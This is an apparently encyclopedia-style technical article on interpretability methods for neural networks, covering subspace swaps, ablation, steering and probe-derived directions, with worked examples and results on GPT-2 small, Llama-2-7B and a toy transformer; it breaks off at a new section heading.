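# Choosing which subspace to swap or ablate in a neural network's hidden states

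## Swapping and ablating part of a hidden state

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers, each of which passes a list of numbers to the next. Interpretability researchers want to know what those numbers represent. For example, they might ask whether part of the list encodes that the subject of a sentence is plural, and whether later layers use that information to produce a verb. One way to find out is to run the network, overwrite part of the list at one layer, let the remaining layers run as usual and observe the output. The overwritten part is usually a subspace, a set of directions that need not line up with individual numbers in the list. Researchers choose these directions in several ways, including training a classifier and following gradients, and different choices can lead to quite different conclusions about the same network.

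### Hidden states and subspaces

A hidden state is the vector of numbers that a network holds at one layer and one token position. A token is a word or part of a word. In a transformer, the architecture behind current language models, the central hidden state is the residual stream. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, describe it in GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model with 12 layers and 12 attention heads in each. The stream starts as the token's embedding, and each attention layer and MLP then adds its output to it. Attention layers move information between token positions, while MLPs are small feed-forward networks that work on one position at a time. At the end, a fixed unembedding matrix converts the stream into a score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary.

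In GPT-2 small, the residual stream is 768 numbers wide. The network may store a variable along a direction, as a weighted sum of many of those numbers, rather than in a single one. If u is a vector of length 1, the dot product u·h measures how far the hidden state h extends along u, and (u·h)u is the projection of h onto u. Several directions together span a subspace. An orthonormal basis for that subspace is a set of unit vectors that span it and are at right angles to each other. If these vectors are the columns of a matrix Q, then QQᵀh is the part of h inside the subspace, and h − QQᵀh is the rest. The number of columns is the rank. Any two orthonormal bases of the same subspace give the same QQᵀ, so the choice of basis doesn't change how h is split.

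### The swap

A subspace swap needs two inputs: a base prompt, which the model is running, and a source prompt, from which the researcher copies values. The new hidden state is

h′ = h_base + QQᵀ(h_source − h_base).

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) introduced this operation as the distributed interchange intervention in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*. They rotate the hidden state into a new basis, overwrite the chosen coordinates with those of the source, and rotate back. *ReFT* (2024) gives the operation as a one-line formula, with the basis vectors as the rows of a matrix R instead of the columns of Q. Others call the operation subspace activation patching. If the columns of Q span the whole space, the formula replaces the entire hidden state, which is ordinary activation patching.

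For example, in three dimensions, let the base state be (2, 1, 0), the source state (1, 5, 7), and the direction u = (0.6, 0, 0.8), which has length 1. The component along u is 1.2 for the base and 6.2 for the source, so the swap adds 5u = (3, 0, 4) to the base, which gives (5, 1, 4). This result has the source's component along u and matches the base in every direction perpendicular to u. Its first coordinate is 5, while the base has 2 there and the source has 1. Because a swap copies a projection rather than individual coordinates, it can produce a vector that neither input produces, and that perhaps no input would.

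Swapping single neurons, though simpler than swapping along a direction, can miss a variable that the network represents. Geiger and colleagues show this with a tiny network that computes logical AND. It rotates its two inputs (each 0 or 1) by 20 degrees to get the values of two hidden neurons, adds them, subtracts 1.8 and outputs "true" if the result is positive. With (0, 1) as the base input and (1, 1) as the source, swapping the first hidden neuron would change the answer to "true" if that neuron held the first input. The result is instead −0.26, which is still "false". Swapping along the direction (0.94, 0.34), where the rotation puts the first input, gives 0.08 and so "true". A researcher who tested only neurons would wrongly conclude that the network has no separate representation of its first input.

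### Ablation and steering

Ablation removes information from a subspace without trying to set a particular new value. It uses the swap formula with an uninformative vector c in place of the source state: h′ = h + QQᵀ(c − h).

| Intervention | What goes into the subspace | What the result can show |
|---|---|---|
| Swap | The matching part of a chosen source prompt's state | Whether the subspace carries a particular variable to the output |
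| Zero ablation | Zeros | Whether the output needs anything there, constant offsets included |
| Mean ablation | The average over a set of reference prompts | Whether the output needs what varies across those prompts |
| Resample ablation | The matching part of a random prompt's state | The same, without an artificial constant |
| Steering | The existing value plus a fixed amount | Whether later layers respond to a push in that direction |

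The choice of c affects the results. Wang and colleagues found that zero ablation gave noisy results, and they suggest this is because zero is an arbitrary value, while later parts of the network may depend on the average activation as a constant offset. Mean ablation preserves that offset, along with everything else the reference prompts have in common, so the choice of prompts determines what it removes. In the task they studied, every prompt contains one name twice. A mean over those prompts would have preserved the repetition, which was part of what they wanted to delete, so they averaged over similar prompts with three unrelated names.

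The argument for using resampled values is that a component then only takes values it would take on some real input. *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), repeats this argument from earlier work. The argument holds for whole components but is weaker for subspaces, because a state that is part base and part source can be a vector that no input produces, as the three-dimensional example showed.

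A resample ablation and a swap use the same arithmetic, but they differ in how the researcher chooses the source and in what counts as success. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) uses the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a model completes with "Rome". The model's hidden states carry the landmark, the language of the sentence, the fact that it is about a location, and much else, and an ablation damages the output if the output depends on any of this information. If the source is "The Louvre is in", only the landmark differs, and the researcher can predict the new answer, "Paris". If the source is an Italian version of the Colosseum prompt, the same procedure traces the language instead.

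The direction of copying also determines what the experiment tests. Copying part of a hidden state from a prompt on which the model shows a behaviour into one on which it does not tests whether that part is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Copying in the opposite direction tests whether the part is necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that neither implies the other. If the behaviour needs two components together, breaking either one destroys it, but restoring only one does not restore the behaviour. If either component is enough by itself, restoring one is sufficient, but breaking only one has no effect.

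Steering adds the same multiple of a direction u to the hidden state for every input. A swap along u also adds a multiple of u, but the multiple depends on the pair of prompts and is zero when their hidden states already agree along u. In steering, the researcher sets the multiple and can make it far larger than any that occurs on real inputs. Successful steering therefore shows that later layers respond to u, but not that the network itself ever writes anything along u.

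### Information that is present but unused

An older test that takes less compute is the probe, a linear model trained to predict a variable from hidden states. An accurate probe proves that the variable is decodable, meaning that the states differ systematically with its value. However, training a probe does not involve the later layers, so its accuracy cannot show that they use the difference.

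In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) trained transformers with two layers and one attention head on strings of nested brackets, where the model has to close whichever bracket opened last. Probes on the residual stream could recover the nesting depth. On the harder versions of the task, their predictions correlated with the true depth at 0.67, but ablating the depth probe's subspace did not lower accuracy. Blocking the attention link from the closing bracket to its matching opening bracket lowered accuracy on widely separated pairs by 0.967 on a scale from 0 to 1, while blocking a random link lowered it by 0.014. However, when the researchers intervened on the queries and keys from which the model computes attention, they found that the depth and distance directions help determine where attention goes. If a prediction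 survives an ablation, the model did not need the ablated subspace to make it, but some part of the network may still have read that subspace.

Large pretrained models show similar gaps. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) found that early in the training of Pythia-6.9B, an open language model with saved checkpoints, a probe could tell whether a subject was singular or plural before the model's output reflected it. The paper attributes this gap to the probe and the unembedding reading the hidden state along different directions. In the smaller Pythia-1B, when hidden states from training step 256 were used to predict the next word, the loss was 1.50 nats lower with the unembedding from step 1000 than with the unembedding from step 256. *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) reports a related gap in models that predict sequences generated by a hidden Markov process. Simple statistics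 about which symbol follows which were easy to decode, but patching them changed the output less than patching a richer summary of the preceding symbols.

### When a swap changes the output

A short calculation makes the gap between decodable and used precise. Suppose that an output y depends linearly on the hidden state, y = r·h + constant. The vector r is the readout direction: moving h along r changes y faster than moving it the same distance any other way. Write d for the difference h_source − h_base. A full swap moves the state by d and so changes the output by r·d. A swap along a single unit vector u moves the state by (u·d)u, and the change in the output is

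Δy = (r·u)(u·d).

The first factor measures how strongly the output responds to u, and the second measures how much the two inputs differ along u. If either is zero, the swap doesn't change the output. A probe can succeed even when the first factor is zero, because it relies only on the second.

In the three-dimensional example, d = (−1, 4, 7). If r = (1, 0, 1), a full swap raises the output by 6.

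- Along (0, 1, 0) the inputs differ by 4, which a probe could pick up, but r has no component there and the effect is 0.
- Along (0.99, 0, 0.14) the output responds strongly, but the two inputs have the same value there, and the effect is again 0.
- Along the earlier direction (0.6, 0, 0.8) the effect is 1.4 × 5 = 7, more than the full swap achieves.

Swapping part of a hidden state can have a larger effect than swapping all of it, because some directions can contribute negatively. For a subspace of higher rank, the effects of the basis vectors add up, and over a complete basis they sum to r·d. Here the full swap includes a contribution of −1 from the remaining basis vector, (0.8, 0, −0.6), which the swap along u leaves out.

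The directions of d and r both reproduce the full effect exactly. If u = d/|d|, the product is (r·d/|d|)|d| = r·d, and if u = r/|r|, the lengths cancel in the same way. These directions are almost 60 degrees apart in the example, so matching the full effect does not identify a single direction in which the network stores the variable. The readout direction r reproduces the full effect for every pair of prompts, whereas d does so for its own pair and for pairs whose difference is parallel to it.

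The assumption of linearity is exact where only a matrix multiplication separates the hidden state from the output, as it does between an MLP's inner activations and what the MLP adds to the residual stream. Heimersheim and Nanda describe the difference between two logits as a mostly linear function of the residual stream, with the normalisation step before the unembedding as the main complication. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, argue that attention scores are also mostly linear in the residual stream, because normalisation rescales different inputs by nearly the same factor. Elsewhere r is a gradient and the identity holds only for small changes, but swaps are often not small.

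### Name position in GPT-2 small

Much of the work on choosing subspaces uses indirect object identification, a task that Wang and colleagues introduced. For example, the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store ..." should be followed by "Mary". A model can solve the task by finding the names, discarding the one that occurs twice and outputting the other. Across 100,000 such prompts, GPT-2 small gave the correct name a higher logit than the repeated one 99.3% of the time, and the average difference was 3.56. Plain accuracy is lower and varies with the setup. Mueller and colleagues measured 92% when the model generated its answer freely, and *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports 79.7% from its own run.

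Wang and colleagues traced the behaviour to 26 attention heads. Name Mover heads, late in the network, attend to one of the names from the last token of the prompt and copy it to the output. S-Inhibition heads, in layers 7 and 8 (counting from 0), add a signal to the residual stream at the last token that makes the Name Movers attend less to the repeated name. According to Makelov and colleagues, most of this signal is about position, meaning either "not the first name" or "not the second name". A single direction could carry this two-valued variable.

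To look for that direction, a researcher takes the prompt above as the base and the same prompt with the first two names reversed ("When John and Mary went to the store") as the source. Mary is the right answer to both. In the base, the repeated name, John, comes second, and the signal turns attention away from the second name. If the swap brings in the source's value, attention should turn away from the first name instead, and the model should answer "John". This answer is wrong for both prompts, so the swap cannot succeed merely by carrying over the source's answer. Makelov and colleagues make the swap at the last token after layer 8, between the heads that write the signal and the heads that use it. The residual stream is a bottleneck at that point because earlier layers have no other route to the later computation at the same position.

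An experiment that changes one place at a time cannot in general show whether the effect it measures would stay the same if something upstream also changed. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, tested this for the link from an S-Inhibition head to a Name Mover head. They fixed the Name Mover's output, altered the S-Inhibition head, and found that the Name Mover's effect on the logits changed by 2.62% of its typical size in the median run. They treat the result as exploratory because their comparison with control heads remains unresolved, but it suggests that the effects on this link are close to additive.

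### Two measures of success

Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps after which the model gives the output that the hypothesis predicts. Mueller and colleagues illustrate it with addition. Suppose a subspace holds the carried 1. The base is 17 + 25, where the units add up to more than 9, and the source is 30 + 47, where they do not. After the swap, the model should answer 32 instead of 42, and each pair of sums for which it gives the predicted answer counts as a success. In the name task, a success is the answer "John". Geiger and colleagues designed distributed alignment search, which trains a subspace by gradient descent so that swaps produce the predicted outputs.

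Fractional logit difference decrease, which Makelov and colleagues use as their main measure, is continuous. Let L be the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Then

FLDD = 1 − L_after / L_before.

A value of 0% means the swap changed nothing, 100% means the two names are tied, and 200% means John now leads by as much as Mary did before the swap. When L is linear in the hidden state, the identity gives the measure directly as −(r·u)(u·d) / L_before.

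The two measures can disagree badly. On a prompt where L = 3.5, Mary is about 33 times as probable as John. If the swap lowers L by 46.7%, to about 1.87, Mary is still more than six times as probable. If this happened on every prompt, the swap's accuracy would be zero. Makelov and colleagues got nearly that result for a direction inside the MLP of layer 8, with a decrease of 46.7% and an accuracy of 4.2%. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, regard 4.2% as a failure to find any relevant structure. They add that a model that gives the right name a probability of 0.505 before the swap and 0.5025 after it would score about 50% on the continuous measure without any change in behaviour.

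Makelov and colleagues defend their measure by arguing that several components often contribute to the same signal, so one that reliably removes half of the logit difference matters even if it never flips an answer alone. This argument is fair for a single MLP but much weaker for the residual stream after layer 8, which already combines the contributions of all earlier components at that position.

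A high average decrease does not guarantee flipped answers either. For one direction in the residual stream, Makelov and colleagues report a decrease of 111.5% and an accuracy of 45.1%. A minority of large reversals can lift the average past 100%, and a word other than the two names may have the highest logit. A swap that merely damages the hidden state also tends to push the decrease towards 100%, because it pulls the two logits together without transferring any variable. Heimersheim and Nanda warn of this effect for logit differences in general and advise checking each logit separately, which shows whether John's rose or Mary's only fell.

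## Subspaces taken from probe weights

A trained probe's weights define directions, which give a researcher a candidate subspace to swap or ablate. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, class the probe among methods with a "representation-only" objective, which ignores how an intervention would affect the output. As a result, two accurate probes for the same variable can give directions with very different effects. Changing only the penalty on large weights when fitting the probe can change which direction the researcher gets.

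### From weights to directions

If the variable is a single number, such as a year, the probe predicts it as w·h + b, where w has one weight per coordinate of the hidden state h, and b is a constant. Dividing w by its length gives a unit vector u, which is used in the swap formula.

A variable with several classes needs a weight vector for each class. The probe computes one score per class and picks the highest. The subspace is the span of the weight vectors. These are rarely at right angles to each other, so the researcher has to orthonormalise them. The Gram–Schmidt procedure takes the vectors one at a time, subtracts the part of each that lies along the earlier ones, and rescales the rest to length 1. The results are the columns of Q. Alternatively, with the weight vectors as the rows of a matrix W, the projection onto their span is

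QQᵀ = Wᵀ(WWᵀ)⁻¹W.

*Primitive Subspaces Mediate Few-Shot Transfer in VLAs* (2026) applied this formula to a version of OpenVLA, a model that controls a robot from images and instructions. The probe predicted which of four basic actions a hidden state belonged to. Ablating the span of its four weight vectors cut the success rate on held-out tasks from 0.62 to 0.30, while ablating random subspaces of the same rank left it at 0.60. Probe weights can therefore identify a subspace that affects the model's performance.

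The subspace can have fewer dimensions than there are weight vectors. The class probabilities depend only on differences between scores, so adding the same vector to every row of W changes no prediction. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) therefore subtracts the average row from each row. For k classes, the resulting rows span at most k − 1 dimensions, so two classes give a single direction and four give at most three. WWᵀ is then no longer invertible, so a pseudoinverse must be used instead of the inverse.

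A singular value decomposition of W also gives an orthonormal basis, and it sorts the basis vectors by how strongly the probe's scores respond to a unit step along each. *Understanding Geometric Representations in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers via Subspace Intervention* (2026) used it to keep only the first few directions of a probe on an image model. A serious weakness is that the sorting doesn't account for how much real hidden states vary along each direction, so the top-ranked directions can be ones along which the states hardly vary.

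### Why least squares favours quiet directions

Suppose a researcher has n hidden states h_j and a target value f_j for each, such as a birth year, and has subtracted the averages from both. Ordinary least squares chooses the weights w that minimise the sum of squared errors, Σ(w·h_j − f_j)². Ridge regression adds a penalty λ|w|² for large weights.

Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, work out what both methods do along the principal components of the hidden states. These are perpendicular directions along which the coordinates are uncorrelated, sorted from the one with the most variance to the one with the least. Let z_j be the coordinate of state j along one component v, and let σ_v² be its variance. Because the coordinates are uncorrelated, the terms that mix different components cancel in the sum, and each weight solves a problem of its own: minimise Σ(w z_j − f_j)²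 + λw². Setting the derivative to zero gives w(Σz_j² + λ) = Σz_j f_j, and dividing by n gives

w = cov / (σ_v² + λ/n),

where cov is the covariance between the coordinate and the target in the sample. Least squares is the case λ = 0, in which the weight is the covariance divided by the variance.

Now take a component that has nothing to do with the target. In a finite sample its covariance with the target will still not be exactly zero. It will typically be about σ_v σ_f/√n, where σ_f is the standard deviation of the target. Dividing by σ_v² gives a typical least-squares weight of

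σ_f / (σ_v √n).

The component's standard deviation σ_v is in the denominator, so the weight grows without limit as σ_v approaches zero. The table compares a low-variance component that doesn't carry the target with one that does, for n = 8,000 and σ_f = 1.

| | Quiet, irrelevant component | Louder, related component |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation σ_v | 0.01 | 2 |
| Correlation with the target | 0.011 (chance) | 0.5 |
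| Covariance | 0.00011 | 1 |
| Least-squares weight | 1.1 | 0.25 |
| Ridge weight, λ = 10,000 | 0.00009 | 0.19 |

With least squares, the irrelevant component gets more than four times the weight of the related one. If these were the only two components, the probe direction would lie 77 degrees away from the related one, and a swap along it would move the state's related component only about 5% of the way to its source value. The large weight barely harms the probe's predictions, because it multiplies a coordinate that varies by only 0.01. The ridge penalty adds λ/n = 1.25 to both denominators, which hardly affects the component with a variance of 4 but divides the weight of the low-variance one by more than 12,000.

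Statisticians have known about this instability since at least 1970, when Hoerl and Kennard proposed ridge regression to improve predictions on new data. Emneby and colleagues focus instead on how it affects interventions.

With a ridge penalty, a component whose correlation with the target is r gets the weight rσ_f σ_v/(σ_v² + λ/n). For a given r, this weight is largest when σ_v equals √(λ/n), which is 1.1 in the example, and it shrinks for components that vary much less or much more. As λ becomes very large, the components' weights become proportional to their covariances with the target. For a variable with two classes, this gives the mean-difference direction.

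### Earlier probes for places and dates

Two earlier studies used regularised probes without examining how the regularisation affected interventions. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) gave Llama-2 models the names of places, people and works, and fitted ridge probes to the hidden state at the last token of each name. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the probes explained 91% of the variance in the locations of places around the world and 84% of the variance in the death years of historical figures. They chose λ by cross-validation, taking the value that gave the best predictions for held-out names.

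Gurnee and Tegmark described how such a probe could find a direction that the model doesn't use. A model might store only which country a place is in, with a separate direction for each country. A probe could then predict latitude well by weighting each country's direction by that country's latitude, even though the model doesn't represent latitude itself. When they held out whole countries from the probes' training data, the errors grew but stayed well below chance.

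*Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models* (Heinzerling and Inui, 2024) uses partial least squares, which chooses directions by their covariance with the target. The first direction it chooses is the one that ridge regression approaches as the penalty λ grows, so the method has a kind of regularisation built in. Seven directions explained 91% of the variance in the birth years that Llama-2-13B gives for well-known people.

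They then added multiples of one direction at a time to the hidden states around the person's name. For Karl Popper, born in 1902, increasing the multiple along the fifth direction moved the model's answer through 1929, 1957 and 1968 to 2012. The first direction predicted best, but the fifth gave the best control. The rank correlation between the multiple and the answer was 0.91 for the first and 0.98 for the fifth. The interventions also had large side effects. Across test names, moving along the main birth-year direction changed answers about death years as well as birth years, with rank correlations of 0.68 and 0.84. Some of the effect on death years is reasonable, since people born later tend to die later.

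### Birth year in Llama-2-7B

Emneby and colleagues chose birth years as the task because these interventions had worked, so a probe that fails on them has probably missed a direction that exists. They took the names of people born between 1900 and 1999 from Heinzerling and Inui's data and gave Llama-2-7B the prompt "[name] was born in 19", so that the next token is the digit of the decade. They computed an expected decade between 0 and 9 from the probabilities of the ten digits. They fitted the probes to 8,000 hidden states, each with 4,096 dimensions, from the last token of the name at layer 8. The target was the true birth year, scaled to a variance of 1.

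To test a direction, they ran the model on one person and swapped in the component along that direction from another person's hidden state. The intervention loss is the mean squared difference between the resulting expected decade and the source person's true decade. They compared three directions:

- the weight vector of a least-squares probe
- the weight vector of a ridge probe, with λ chosen from a range of values to give the lowest intervention loss
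- a direction trained by distributed alignment search (DAS) on the intervention loss itself

The table gives the results and those from a second experiment on a toy transformer. Probe loss is the mean squared error of a linear prediction of the target. DAS doesn't train a probe, so its probe loss comes from a prediction fitted afterwards to the DAS subspace.

| Model | Method | Probe loss | Intervention loss | Variance along the direction | Angle to DAS |
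|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | Least squares | 0.067 | 13.7 | 0.021 | 84.7° |
| Llama-2-7B | Ridge, λ = 10,000 | 0.25 | 7.1 | 3.8 | 26.3° |
| Llama-2-7B | DAS | 0.69 | 6.4 | 8.3 | 0° |
| Toy transformer | Least squares | 0.000095 | 0.21 | 0.000000012 | 89.8° |
| Toy transformer | Ridge, λ = 0.1 | 0.0040 | 0.0020 | 5.1 | 28.9° |
| Toy transformer | DAS | 0.0032 | 0.0019 | 9.7 | 0° |

On Llama, the least-squares probe has by far the lowest probe loss, but swapping along its direction gives an intervention loss of 13.7, the same as no swap. The ridge probe decodes less well, but swapping along its direction roughly halves the intervention loss. Swapping along the DAS direction lowers the loss slightly more, although a prediction from that direction explains only about 31% of the variance in birth years. The ridge direction is 26.3 degrees from the DAS direction, so about 80% of its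 squared length lies along the DAS direction, compared with less than 1% for the least-squares direction, which is 84.7 degrees away.

Halving this loss is only a modest success, because the loss squares the remaining distance. If a swap moved every prediction the same fraction of the way from the base's decade to the source's, it would reach a loss of 7.1 by covering 28% of the distance and 6.4 by covering 32%. Always answering the average decade would score about 6.9, if the model's unedited predictions are correct and the researchers drew the two people independently. Emneby and colleagues say that these directions give partial control. The result is good evidence that the ridge direction affects the output and the least-squares direction does not, but much weaker evidence that either ridge or DAS has isolated the model's representation of birth year.

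The researchers also swapped one principal component at a time and measured how far the expected decade moved. The least-squares probe's weight was concentrated on components that moved it very little, while the ridge probe's weight was concentrated on components that moved it a lot. Components with almost no effect alone might still have an effect in combination, so the researchers used DAS to search for an effective direction within the span of the 100 components with the largest least-squares weights. It found none. On Llama, however, those 100 components hold only 34.8% of the least-squares probe's squared weight, so the search left most of the probe direction unexamined.

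### A transformer with a known right answer

For the toy transformer, a formula gives the true effect of changing what the model represents, whereas for a language model's representation of a birth year, that effect is partly guesswork. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, trained this network, with 4 layers and hidden states 64 numbers wide, on strings from a hidden Markov process called Mess3. The process is always in one of three states, moves between them at random and emits one of three symbols at each step. An observer who sees only the symbols does best by keeping a probability for each state and updating all three after every symbol. These probabilities are the belief, and they determine the best prediction of the next symbol.

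Shai and colleagues used linear regression to decode the beliefs from the residual stream. When projected onto a two-dimensional plane in the residual stream, the network's hidden states formed the same fractal pattern as the exact beliefs. They ran several controls, including a regression on shuffled beliefs, which did not produce the pattern, but they did not intervene on the plane.

Emneby and colleagues intervened on the same trained network. They fitted the probes to every possible sequence of one to eight symbols, 9,840 in all, weighting each by its probability. The three belief probabilities always sum to 1, so the three weight vectors span only a plane. To steer the network from one belief to another, they made the smallest change to the hidden state that would change the probes' predictions by the right amount. Then they compared the network's prediction of the next symbol with the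 one the new belief implies. They repeated this for 496 target beliefs from each of three starting points.

Edits based on the ridge probe brought the network close to the right predictions, with an intervention loss of 0.0020, compared with 0.21 for edits based on the least-squares probe. The angle in the table is the larger of the two principal angles between the planes, which is zero only if the planes coincide. The restricted search is more convincing here than on Llama because the seven heaviest components hold over 99.9% of the least-squares probe's squared weight, and DAS found no effective direction among them.

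Sampling noise cannot explain this failure, because the data include every sequence. The formula still applies, since least squares magnifies any covariance with a low-variance component, whatever its source. A single component with a variance of about 10⁻¹⁸ accounts for 91.5% of the squared weight. Emneby and colleagues do not determine why this component covaries with the belief. Rounding error is one possibility, as the component's standard deviation of about 10⁻⁹ is close to the limits of ordinary computer arithmetic.

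### Held-out accuracy as a warning

The usual guard against a bad probe is to test it on data not used to fit it. This works on Llama. When Emneby and colleagues held out a fifth of the prompts, the least-squares probe's loss rose from 0.05 on its training data to 0.38 on the held-out prompts, while the ridge probe's rose only from 0.27 to 0.28. On the toy transformer, the same test leads to the wrong choice of probe. The least-squares probe, which is the inert one, had a loss of 0.00043 on held-out sequences, about a tenth of the ridge probe's 0.0049.

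On Llama, the probe's error jumps from 0.05 on its training examples to 0.38 on held-out ones, almost exactly what ordinary overfitting would produce. If the best possible linear prediction has an error of s, then for roughly Gaussian data, least squares with p weights and n examples has an error of about s(1 − p/n) on its own examples and s/(1 − p/n) on new ones. With p = 4,096 and n = 6,400, 1 − p/n is 0.36, so the training error implies s ≈ 0.14 and a held-out error of about 0.39.

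This estimate also suggests that the components ridge suppresses are not all noise. An s of 0.14 is half the ridge probe's held-out loss of 0.28, so a probe with unlimited data could predict birth years much better by using components that ridge gives little weight. Emneby and colleagues report that 3,976 of the 4,096 components have a covariance with birth year within three standard errors of zero, but many of these could still have small, real correlations with it. They measured the covariances on half of the prompts, and 4,000 examples are far too few to detect a correlation of 0.01. If all 3,976 components had that correlation with birth year and were uncorrelated with each other, they would together explain 40% of its variance. Some of what the least-squares probe decodes may therefore be real information that has little effect on this output.

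### Inert directions and small edits

A swap along a quiet direction does nothing partly because it hardly changes the hidden state. In the first-order formula for its effect, (r·u)(u·d), the second factor is small. In Llama, the typical difference between two people is 0.2 along the least-squares direction and 2.8 along the ridge direction. The ridge swap is more than 13 times as large, so it would have 13 times the effect even if the output were equally sensitive to both directions.

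Sensitivity may differ much less across directions than variance does. *Variance Is Not Importance* (2026) reports that in GPT-2, two of the 768 dimensions hold 90% of the variance of the residual stream after block 3, while sensitivity, averaged over tokens, is about the same in all directions. If Llama-2-7B is similar, the size of the edit could account for most of the gap between the two probes. The search among the 100 heaviest components has the same limitation, because swaps within a span of low-variance components are also small. The edits to the toy transformer are small too, because least-squares weights are very large. With one weight vector w, the smallest change to the hidden state that shifts the prediction by a given amount has a length of that amount divided by |w|.

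Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, ran into this problem when ablating probe directions in small sequence models. In a pretrained Mamba model that had learned to track whether a string contains an odd number of ones, ablating the probe direction lowered performance by 0.02%. The direction carried no more of the hidden state's variance than a random one, so Jiang concluded that the small drop did not show whether the model used it. Removing a larger subspace of probe directions destroyed most of the performance. Jiang proposes disregarding the ablation of a single direction if that direction carries less than three times the variance of a random one.

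Edit size does not explain every inert direction. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a probe for the truth of statements in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a language model from Google. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a hidden state as a sum of a few learned directions, or features. Ablating the 16 features most closely aligned with the probe direction removed 13.9% of the length of the hidden state and flipped 6.1% of the model's true-or-false answers. They then ablated 16 features that ranked high for both alignment with the probe and the output's sensitivity to them. This removed 5.7% of the length but flipped 12.1% of the answers. Since the smaller edit flipped more answers, the output's sensitivity to the two sets must have differed.

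Whether edit size undermines the result of Emneby and colleagues depends on the question. A swap of natural size is the right test of whether a direction contributes to the output on real inputs, and a direction along which real inputs barely differ does not contribute. The swap cannot show whether later layers would respond to a larger change along that direction. The direction could be causally disconnected, meaning that its value never affects later layers, or dormant, meaning that it barely varies but would change the output if it varied more. Edits of the same length along both probe directions would distinguish these cases, but they would push the hidden state to values that no real input produces.

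### How the penalty was chosen

Emneby and colleagues fitted about a dozen ridge probes and kept the one with the lowest intervention loss, so the interventions that measured the probe's success also selected it. They chose layer 8 in a similar way, from a sweep in which every layer had its own best ridge probe. Choosing among a dozen candidates allows little overfitting, and it is still informative that a probe fitted only to birth years can come within 26.3 degrees of a direction trained only on interventions. But repeating the success would require running interventions as well as fitting probes.

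Choosing the penalty λ for accuracy, as Gurnee and Tegmark did, may give a different probe than choosing it for interventions. On the toy transformer, least squares has higher held-out accuracy than the probe with the penalty that works best for interventions. The variance of the direction doesn't identify the best λ for interventions either, because it keeps rising with λ while the intervention loss on Llama falls and then rises again.

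Emneby and colleagues also consider whether ridge merely finds the directions that vary most. They point out that the top principal component in Llama has a variance of 25,570, about 6,700 times that of the ridge direction, and that the ridge probe largely ignores it. This rules out a simple preference for variance, but it doesn't show that the component is unrelated to birth year. At λ = 10,000, the formula limits the weight of a component with that much variance to 0.006 even if it correlates perfectly with the target, while a perfectly correlated component with a standard deviation of 1.1 would get a weight of 0.45.

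Their derivation shows only that least squares tends to pick low-variance, irrelevant directions. The evidence that ridge regression finds useful ones is empirical and comes from one language model, one property and one toy network. The side effects that Heinzerling and Inui reported are a particular concern here, because in Llama-2-7B they were almost as strong as the intended effects. Averaged over properties, the rank correlation was 0.65 for the targeted property and 0.53 for the others. A direction that shifts the predicted decade might therefore encode something like "larger number" rather than birth year, and the intervention loss would not reveal this. A single straight direction may also be too simple. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) fitted a curved set of points to the release dates of songs, books and films in the same model.

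### Logistic probes

Most probes in practice are logistic, predicting a class rather than a number. The derivation does not cover them, but they have their own instability. Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) explain in *RAPTOR* that when a plane separates the two classes perfectly, as is common with wide hidden states and few examples, logistic regression without a penalty has no finite solution, because scaling up the weights always lowers the loss. A ridge penalty restores a finite solution. When they repeatedly dropped a fifth of the examples and refitted, the directions agreed more closely if they tuned the penalty than if they fixed it in advance, with a median cosine similarity of 0.90 against 0.81. They tuned it for accuracy on validation data, so the comparison does not show which penalty gives the most effective direction.

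The strength of the penalty can change a logistic probe's direction almost completely with little effect on its accuracy. Tiwari and colleagues fitted logistic probes for truth with four penalty strengths, and training accuracy stayed between 0.98 and 1.00. They compared the 30 features with the largest weights in each penalised probe with the top 30 in the unpenalised one. The overlap (shared features divided by all features in either list) fell from 0.62 to 0.43 and then to 0.07 as the penalty grew. They left the logistic probe out of their main analysis for this reason.

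*CausalGym* (2024), a benchmark of linguistic tasks, provides direct evidence on interventions. It scores a swap by how far it shifts the odds from the word that fits the base prompt to the word that fits the source. For classification probes on Pythia-14m, a very small language model, a ridge penalty raised the score from 0.80 to as much as 1.15. On the somewhat larger Pythia-31m, it raised the score from 1.75 to 2.18. These gains are in the same direction as those that Emneby and colleagues found for regression, but much smaller. An L1 penalty, which pushes the weights on individual coordinates to exactly zero, instead lowered the score on Pythia-14m to 0.38 at its mildest setting and to 0 at a strong one.

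Standardizing the hidden states before fitting a probe can undo the benefit of ridge. Many researchers, including Gao and colleagues, divide each coordinate by its standard deviation, fit the probe, and then divide each weight by the same standard deviation to return to the original scale. Jiang notes that this last division enlarges the weights on coordinates that barely vary. If the coordinates are uncorrelated, the ridge regression weight after both divisions is rσ_f / (σ_v(1 + λ/n)). The penalty then shrinks every weight by the same factor, so the direction is the same as with least squares. In the worked example, the irrelevant component would remain more than four times as large as the relevant one at any value of λ. The effect will be less extreme in real hidden states, whose coordinates are correlated, but researchers who rely on ridge to suppress low-variance directions should still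 check the variance of the unscaled hidden states along the final direction.

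## Differences of class means, and directions between them and the probe

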